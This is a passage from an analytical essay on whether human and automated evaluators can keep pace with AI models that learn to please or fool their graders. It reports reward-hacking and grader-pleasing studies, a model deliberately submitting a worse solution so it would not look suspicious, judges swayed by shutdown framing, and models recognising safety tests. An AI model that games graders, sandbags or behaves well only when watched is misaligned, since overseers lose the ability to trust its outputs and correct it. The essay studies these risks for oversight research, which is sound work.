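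Gao and his co-authors compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model gained less from optimization, probably because its answers were better to begin with. The gap between the two scores grew by about the same amount for both models, so the larger one didn't exploit the reward model more.

That result is weak evidence against the growth premise. Two sizes can't establish a trend, and both models were tiny by today's standards. They also wrote their answers without first reasoning about the task or who would grade it. A model that works out what its grader wants can use that knowledge to exploit the grader, which neither of these models could do.

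### Siding with the grader

Højmark and colleagues looked for that ability in versions of OpenAI's o3 from a run without safety training. They tested honesty as well as coding style. In the honesty test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest, and it could finish a coding task only by breaking the promise. One copy had been trained on documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other copy's documents, it was the other way round.

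| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time before training on any documents, so its usual behaviour was already close to what the first set of documents would lead one to expect. The early version's results are harder to interpret. Both sets of documents made it break the promise much less often, perhaps simply because so much of their text was about honesty.

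Training a model to cheat strengthened the same tendency. Højmark and colleagues compared gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with a version that had learned to exploit flaws in its tests. The documents shifted the ordinary model's behaviour towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the cheating version's by 86.

The tendency may not appear in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 4, 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect didn't appear. This doesn't refute the original result, because it was a course project on a different model and OpenAI's run probably involved much more reinforcement learning. But it suggests that reinforcement learning on automatically graded tasks isn't enough by itself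 to produce the effect.

The missing ingredient may be variety in the training environments. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 tasks that all come from one environment. A narrow habit, such as skipping the difficult tests, can earn reward on all 1,000. If the tasks are spread evenly across 100 environments, each narrow habit can earn reward on only about ten, but working out what the grader rewards can still help on every task.

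Researchers have started to model this argument mathematically. *Physics of RL*, a forum post, uses a toy model in which more varied training makes reward-seeking reasoning more likely to dominate by the end, even if it is very rare at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It also predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

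If that is right, the tendency to please graders should grow as developers train models on more kinds of tasks. Varied training also makes models useful for more kinds of work, so the tendency would grow with capability.

### Where the tendency shows up

Anthropic researchers got a more reassuring result in August 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, they trained a version of Claude on the most flawed tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model cheated readily on graded tasks, but it refused harmful requests unrelated to grading, such as help with a terrorist plot, as reliably as the ordinary version did.

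However, the model would do some of the things it had refused to do if the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader easy to see. This limits the damage for most users, since nobody grades their conversations, but it is less reassuring for raters because they do the grading.

Developers can also train models to be more honest. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that OpenAI added a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness and openness about reasoning. The model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks, including some that measure sycophancy, deception and reward hacking. Training on health conversations alone also reduced deception and reward hacking outside that domain.

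This is good evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't have to make models worse. But it is hard to settle the question with benchmarks, because they have graders too. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that does whatever its grader rewards can score as well on a test of honesty as an honest model. They saw some models recognize a test of reward-seeking and side with the user because that looked like the answer the graders wanted.

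### Pleasing a grader and fooling one

A tendency to please graders is different from an ability to fool them. Pleasing a grader who can tell good work from bad means doing good work, so this tendency does harm only where the grader makes mistakes. The late version of o3 would break a promise to satisfy its grader, but the experiment didn't test whether it could get bad work past anyone. Wen's models got more wrong answers past people, but there is no sign that they represented their evaluators. One probe, a tool that reads a model's internal activity, had detected deliberately planted flaws in another model almost perfectly but did little better than chance on these models' programs. This would be expected if training had changed the outputs without producing anything like an intention to deceive, though the probe may have been too weak.

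The share of mistakes that raters accept (the false positive rate) depends on both how often a model disguises its mistakes and how well it does so. As an invented example, suppose raters accept 30% of a model's ordinary mistakes and 60% of those it disguises. If it disguises a tenth of its mistakes, the false positive rate is 33%. If training makes it disguise half of them, the rate rises to 45%, even though the model is no better at fooling raters. Once it disguises all of them, the rate reaches 60% and rises further only if the model gets better at disguising mistakes or raters get worse at noticing them.

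So a growing tendency to please graders could raise evaluator influence for a while and then stop mattering. Whether influence kept growing after that would depend on models' ability to fool graders, and there is little evidence about that ability. In 2022, Gao and his co-authors found no increase in it with model size. In Wen's experiment, training did increase it, but under conditions that left the models little else to learn.

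At least one model seems to have accepted a lower score to avoid scrutiny, which goes beyond trying to please its grader. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model, which had gained access to the correct answers to a task without permission. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". We can't tell from one incident how often models do this or whether a careful person would have noticed.

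## Do evaluators improve as models do?

A model could become much better at making wrong answers look right without misleading its evaluators more often, as long as the evaluators got better at catching those answers just as quickly.

The Elo formula that researchers use to rate debaters can also describe the contest between a model and its evaluator. Suppose the model's skill at disguising mistakes and the evaluator's skill at spotting them start out equal, so that half of the wrong answers pass. If both gain 100 points with each new generation of models, half still pass. If the model gains 100 and the evaluator only 50, 57% of wrong answers pass after one generation and 95% after ten, even though the evaluator improves every time.

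### Human raters have become harsher

People judge AI more severely than they used to. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1,260,967 votes cast on Chatbot Arena between May 2023 and August 2024. Visitors to the site write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models, and vote for one answer, a tie, or "both are bad". The study used only votes on models that stayed the same throughout, such as dated versions of GPT-4.

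For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an average share of 17.1%. Fourteen pairs were compared often in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose for all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The rise also appeared on easy English prompts, so harder questions don't seem to explain it. A change in who was voting doesn't seem to explain it either, because the same voters became harsher by 1.90 points a month. People who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. Meanwhile, the models on the site improved so much that a typical one from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Yet voters rejected both answers about as often at the end of the period (20.6%) as at the start (19.4%).

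Harsher raters are not necessarily harder to fool. A voter may reject more answers because she expects more of them or because she notices more of their flaws, and Chen, Zheng and Zhu acknowledge that her vote doesn't show which. Expecting more can backfire. Suppose again that one answer gets a 7 and deserves it, while a confident-sounding one gets a 9 but deserves a 6. A rater who accepts anything above 5 accepts both. If she raises her bar to 8, she rejects the better answer and keeps the misleading one.

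Voters' judgment may not have improved during 2024. When they picked a winner between two answers, they chose the stronger model's answer about two-thirds of the time, and this share didn't change over the year. If voters had been learning to see through weak answers, the share should have risen. But the researchers worked out which model was stronger from the votes themselves, so a trick that fooled most voters would have counted as strength.

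The stable rankings also limit how much rising standards can improve training. Reward models usually learn from comparisons, and holding both answers to a higher standard doesn't change which one the rater prefers. Higher standards matter more when raters judge whether a single answer is acceptable, as they might when a company is deciding whether to release a model.

These votes are also more than two years old. Many visitors could find fault with a 2024 model's answer by reading it, but that may no longer be true of the best models' answers. Chen, Zheng and Zhu suggest using answers with known flaws to distinguish higher standards from closer scrutiny. Repeating the test every year would show whether people are catching more mistakes or just complaining more.

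### Models that find the flaws

If a model can point out flaws, a rater doesn't have to find every one herself. Software offers some of the clearest measurements of this ability, because anyone can confirm a bug by running the program. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gave nine models the source code of programs with 21 known bugs. A model got credit for a bug only if it submitted an input that made the faulty and repaired versions of the program behave differently.

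| Model reviewing the code | Bugs found, of 21 | Bugs found, of the 9 that no model remembered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 15 | 5 |

The table includes the last column because newer models had probably read about some of the bugs in training. When Anthropic asked about them without showing the code, recent models recalled at least eight of the ten bugs disclosed by the end of 2024. Memory may therefore explain part of the rise from 1 to 15, but newer models also found more of the bugs that none of them remembered.

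Frequent false alarms from a reviewer would waste a rater's time, but the rate can be low. Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws* (2026) reports that Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with an earlier Mythos model, which flagged 6,202 serious flaws. Anthropic and six security firms assessed 1,752 of these and confirmed more than 90%. The projects' maintainers couldn't fix flaws as fast as the model found them. Raters could face a similar problem if they have to check a long list of objections to every answer.

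An AI reviewer helps less if it misses the same mistakes as the rater. Suppose the rater misses 40% of a model's mistakes and the reviewer misses 30%. If their misses are unrelated, only 12% of the mistakes get past both. If the rater also misses everything the reviewer misses, 30% get past both.

The bug tests probably show reviewers at their best. An input that breaks a program proves that the program has a bug, but when a reviewer says a legal analysis is one-sided, the rater still has to decide whether to believe it. The reviewer is then doing part of the job of a debate opponent, but the rater has to judge its argument as well as the original answer.

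Knowing what counts as a mistake also makes a large difference. Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of the 21 bugs when given only the code, and 20 when the researchers also told it which rule each program was supposed to follow. Most of what raters judge has no such rule. The tests also didn't involve a person deciding whether to accept a model's work, so they don't measure how much a reviewer lowers the share of wrong answers that raters accept.

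### When the judge is a model

Developers often replace human evaluators with a model. An automated judge can be easy to sway, as Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) found in *Context Over Content* by changing one sentence in its instructions.

Gupta's team collected 1,520 answers, ranging from harmless to openly dangerous, and had three models judge each one safe or unsafe. Each judge saw every answer four times, with different instructions each time. One set of instructions gave only the task. Each of the other three added one consequence for the model being evaluated: retraining if it scored low, permanent shutdown if it scored low, or release to millions of users if it scored high.

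The added sentence usually made the judges more lenient. In the most extreme case, DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, flagged 33.1% of subtly harmful answers under the plain instructions but only 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to release, which should have made it stricter. The share of harmless answers it flagged fell only from 9.4% to 8.1%, so the judge mostly became worse at telling harmful answers from harmless ones.

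Gupta and colleagues also ran a keyword search of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for any mention of these consequences and found none in 4,560 judgments. The search can miss indirect references, but a developer checking the judge by reading its reasoning would probably have noticed nothing wrong.

The judges weren't very good at this task even with the plain instructions. None flagged more than 39% of the subtly harmful answers in one of the main test sets, though the researchers made these answers ambiguous on purpose, so we can't infer much from this figure about everyday rating. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, flagged the same share as a Qwen model with 72 billion, and the added sentences swayed it at least as much as they swayed Qwen. The two models come from different developers, so this is weak evidence about the effect of size, but it does show that a larger judge isn't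 always better.

A cleaner test would vary the size of both persuader and listener within one family of models. Roy (2025), in *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, ran this test on Qwen models of four sizes, from 1.8 billion to 14 billion parameters, with each model playing both roles. But Roy measured how far the listener's beliefs moved in any direction, which can't distinguish a listener that gives up a false belief after a good argument from one that falls for a bad argument.

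### How an automated judge differs from a regulator

An automated judge's weights, the numbers it learned in training, don't change while it is judging, so the same trick can work on it repeatedly. It improves only when its developer notices the problem and replaces or retrains it. Officials, by contrast, usually trust a company less after discovering that it misled them, and a scandal can change how a whole agency behaves.

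A model in training also gets far more chances to fool its evaluator than a company gets with a regulator. Suppose one submission in 10,000 happens to fool the evaluator completely. A company that makes 50 submissions has about a 0.5% chance of this ever happening. A model that writes a million answers during training will succeed about 100 times, and each high score makes it more likely to repeat what worked. The company also risks its reputation with each attempt.

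Automated judges also share blind spots. If three people each accept 30% of wrong answers and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority of them will accept about 22%, and a majority of five such people will accept about 16%. Five copies of the same judge give much the same verdict, so a majority of them will still accept about 30%. Judges from different companies may also make the same mistakes if they were trained on much of the same text. In the worst case, the judge makes the same error as the model it is judging and accepts the wrong answer without any persuasion.

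Some of these differences help the developer. Nobody can influence an automated judge by offering it a job in the industry, and it doesn't get tired. A developer can also test it on thousands of answers with known mistakes before relying on it. In Gupta's experiment, for example, the researchers showed each judge the same answer under four sets of instructions, which no one could do with a government official without the official noticing. Developers can therefore measure an automated judge's weaknesses much more precisely than a legislature can measure an agency's, although they still have to look for them.

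### Reading a model's internal activity

Raters and automated judges usually see only what a model writes. Interpretability researchers examine the calculations inside the model, which could reveal something its answer leaves out.

A model's internal activity at any moment is a long list of numbers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together to translate such lists into English. One copy turns the numbers into a description, and the other tries to rebuild the numbers from that description alone. Both copies get a higher reward the closer the rebuilt list is to the original, so the description has to carry information about the model's internal activity.

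Anthropic used this tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a test in which the model learned that an engineer who planned to shut it down was having an affair. The model refused to blackmail him and never wrote that it suspected a test, but the tool's descriptions included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". In ten of 16 evaluations, the tool found signs in more than 5% of cases that the model recognized a test, while in most evaluations the model almost never mentioned it. Good behaviour in a test is a less reassuring basis for releasing a model if it behaves well only when it recognizes a test.

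Such tools are becoming more necessary partly because an easier method, reading a model's written reasoning, is becoming less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people learn less from reading it. OpenAI also found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

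Lindsey's team at Anthropic used to aim for a full explanation of how models work, but now puts more effort into tools that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on translations of models' internal activity, but the team says these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

The descriptions may be false, because the training rewards any description from which the second copy can rebuild the numbers. A copy of the model under examination also writes them, and a person has to decide whether to believe them. A plausible but false description could mislead that person, just as a plausible but false answer could. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods.

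Earlier tools also fell short of expectations. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, researchers spent years mapping combinations of a model's artificial neurons to concepts, but different teams drew different maps of the same model. Using the maps to detect lies generally worked no better than simpler methods. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up on fully reverse-engineering models and turned to more practical problems, according to Smith and colleagues in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

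In a more hopeful sign, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argued in October 2026 that most neurons in large models are much easier to understand than researchers had believed. In early checks of one Qwen model, he estimated that about 90% of the neuron signals had one main function. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls this work important but denies that it means interpretability will soon be solved.

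Even a perfect tool of this kind would catch only some misleading answers. If a model internally represents an answer as wrong but presents it as right, its internal activity may reveal the mismatch. If training has only made errors that the model doesn't represent as errors look more convincing, as may have happened with Wen and colleagues' models, there may be no mismatch to detect.

### Proofs that a machine can check

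Some work can be checked mechanically, so the evaluator doesn't need to be persuaded. For example, a program called a proof checker confirms that each step of a proof written in a formal language follows from the rules. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if the model writing the proof makes things up, because the checker rejects any invalid proof. A confident tone has no effect on the checker, so the model can't influence its verdict on an invalid proof unless the checker has a bug.

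This remains true when the work is too long for anyone to read. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof is about 17 million lines long in the formal language Lean. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the organization that develops Lean ran the proof through its checker and declared "full confidence" in it a day later. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich told the Associated Press, in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), that the computer was "way pickier than I am" and that he didn't yet understand the proof.

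Proof checkers can have bugs. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* mentions a bug in the summer of 2026 that briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Programmers have written the core of Lean's checker several times in different languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. Running a proof through several versions therefore adds real protection, unlike asking several copies of the same automated judge.

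Anthropic applied the same idea to ordinary software in October 2026. The Ukrainian outlet РБК-Украина reports in *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* that Claude turned existing tests for 123 open-source libraries into mathematical statements. It then proved that 239 entry points, the places where other programs call the libraries' code, wouldn't crash under stated conditions. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs. Claude also found bugs that conventional testing had missed for years. One of them, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory.

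Each of these proofs covers only the properties, inputs and assumptions written into it. They apply only to programs that do one thing at a time, compiled for RISC-V chips and running in a simulated version of Linux. A library that never crashes can still return the wrong answer every time, unless someone has specified the right answer and proved that the library returns it.

A person still has to judge whether the statement proved is the one that matters. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, notes that somebody must specify how software should behave before an AI can verify it, and that designers can't foresee everything that will go wrong once people use it. If a model writes the specification too, it could choose one that is easy to satisfy but sounds stronger than it is. This is usually a smaller problem in mathematics. When Claude produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September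 2026, a separate program confirmed that the statement matched the one in a library mathematicians already used. Nobody has a comparable statement of what makes an essay insightful or medical advice kind.

### Longer tasks, harder scoring

Proof checking helps evaluate long work, but much of the long work that models now do can't be written as a proof. METR, an organization that tests AI models, tracks the length of tasks that models complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that this length was about an hour in March 2025 and now reaches up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It is doubling about every 3.6 months. Models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

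At that pace, the length of task that models can manage grows about tenfold each year. If a rater spends an hour checking work that would have taken a person ten hours, a year later she would need ten hours to check the new work as thoroughly. Few developers would pay for that, so she will probably check a smaller share of the work or judge it by how it looks. Oliveira and colleagues saw evaluators rely on appearance as their tasks became denser, and called the growing effort of checking a "verification burden".

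Checking work can take much less time than doing it, so raters may be able to evaluate longer tasks without spending proportionally more time. A rater can test whether a program runs without rewriting it, and she can have another model examine the parts she has no time for. Whether checking keeps up as models improve depends on the task. A 27-hour task with a numerical answer anyone can verify may be easier to score than a ten-minute conversation about whether to leave a job.

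Some people who build models expect human raters to fall behind eventually. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* quotes Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who wrote at OpenAI in 2023 that "humans won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us". Leike, now at Anthropic, hopes to build a model that is as good as people at AI safety research, and that people trust more than themselves to do it well. People would then mainly have to evaluate that one model, but a mistake in that evaluation could affect every verdict the model gave afterwards.

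### Do regulators keep up any better?

Regulators also have trouble keeping pace with what they oversee. The workplace safety agency OSHA, for example, lost staff while the number of workers under its rules almost doubled. Agencies compete for experts with the companies they regulate, which can usually pay more. If a technology changes quickly, officials may still be learning about the last version when the next one arrives.

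AI evaluators have an advantage over regulators because the same progress that makes a model's mistakes harder to spot also improves the tools for spotting them. A developer can give its raters a better AI reviewer as soon as it has trained one. A regulatory agency needs a legislature to approve more staff, and its budget doesn't automatically grow with the companies it regulates.

But the developer decides how much of that progress to use for checking. It chooses and pays its own judges and benefits when its model passes, much as the factories in Gujarat chose and paid their own pollution auditors before the reform. The developer has some reason to want accurate verdicts, since a model that fools its raters may later fail its customers, but that reason is weaker when customers can't spot the mistakes either.

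Outside evaluators could reduce this conflict of interest if they got enough access. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations, including Apollo Research and METR, to examine its models from within the company. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo will have six people there for four months. They will study whether training encouraged models to work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information from their reports, but it may not ask them to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

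Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's earlier pledge to give outsiders the same access as employees. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Regulators who rely on a company for information face a similar problem, and using a better model to check answers wouldn't solve it.
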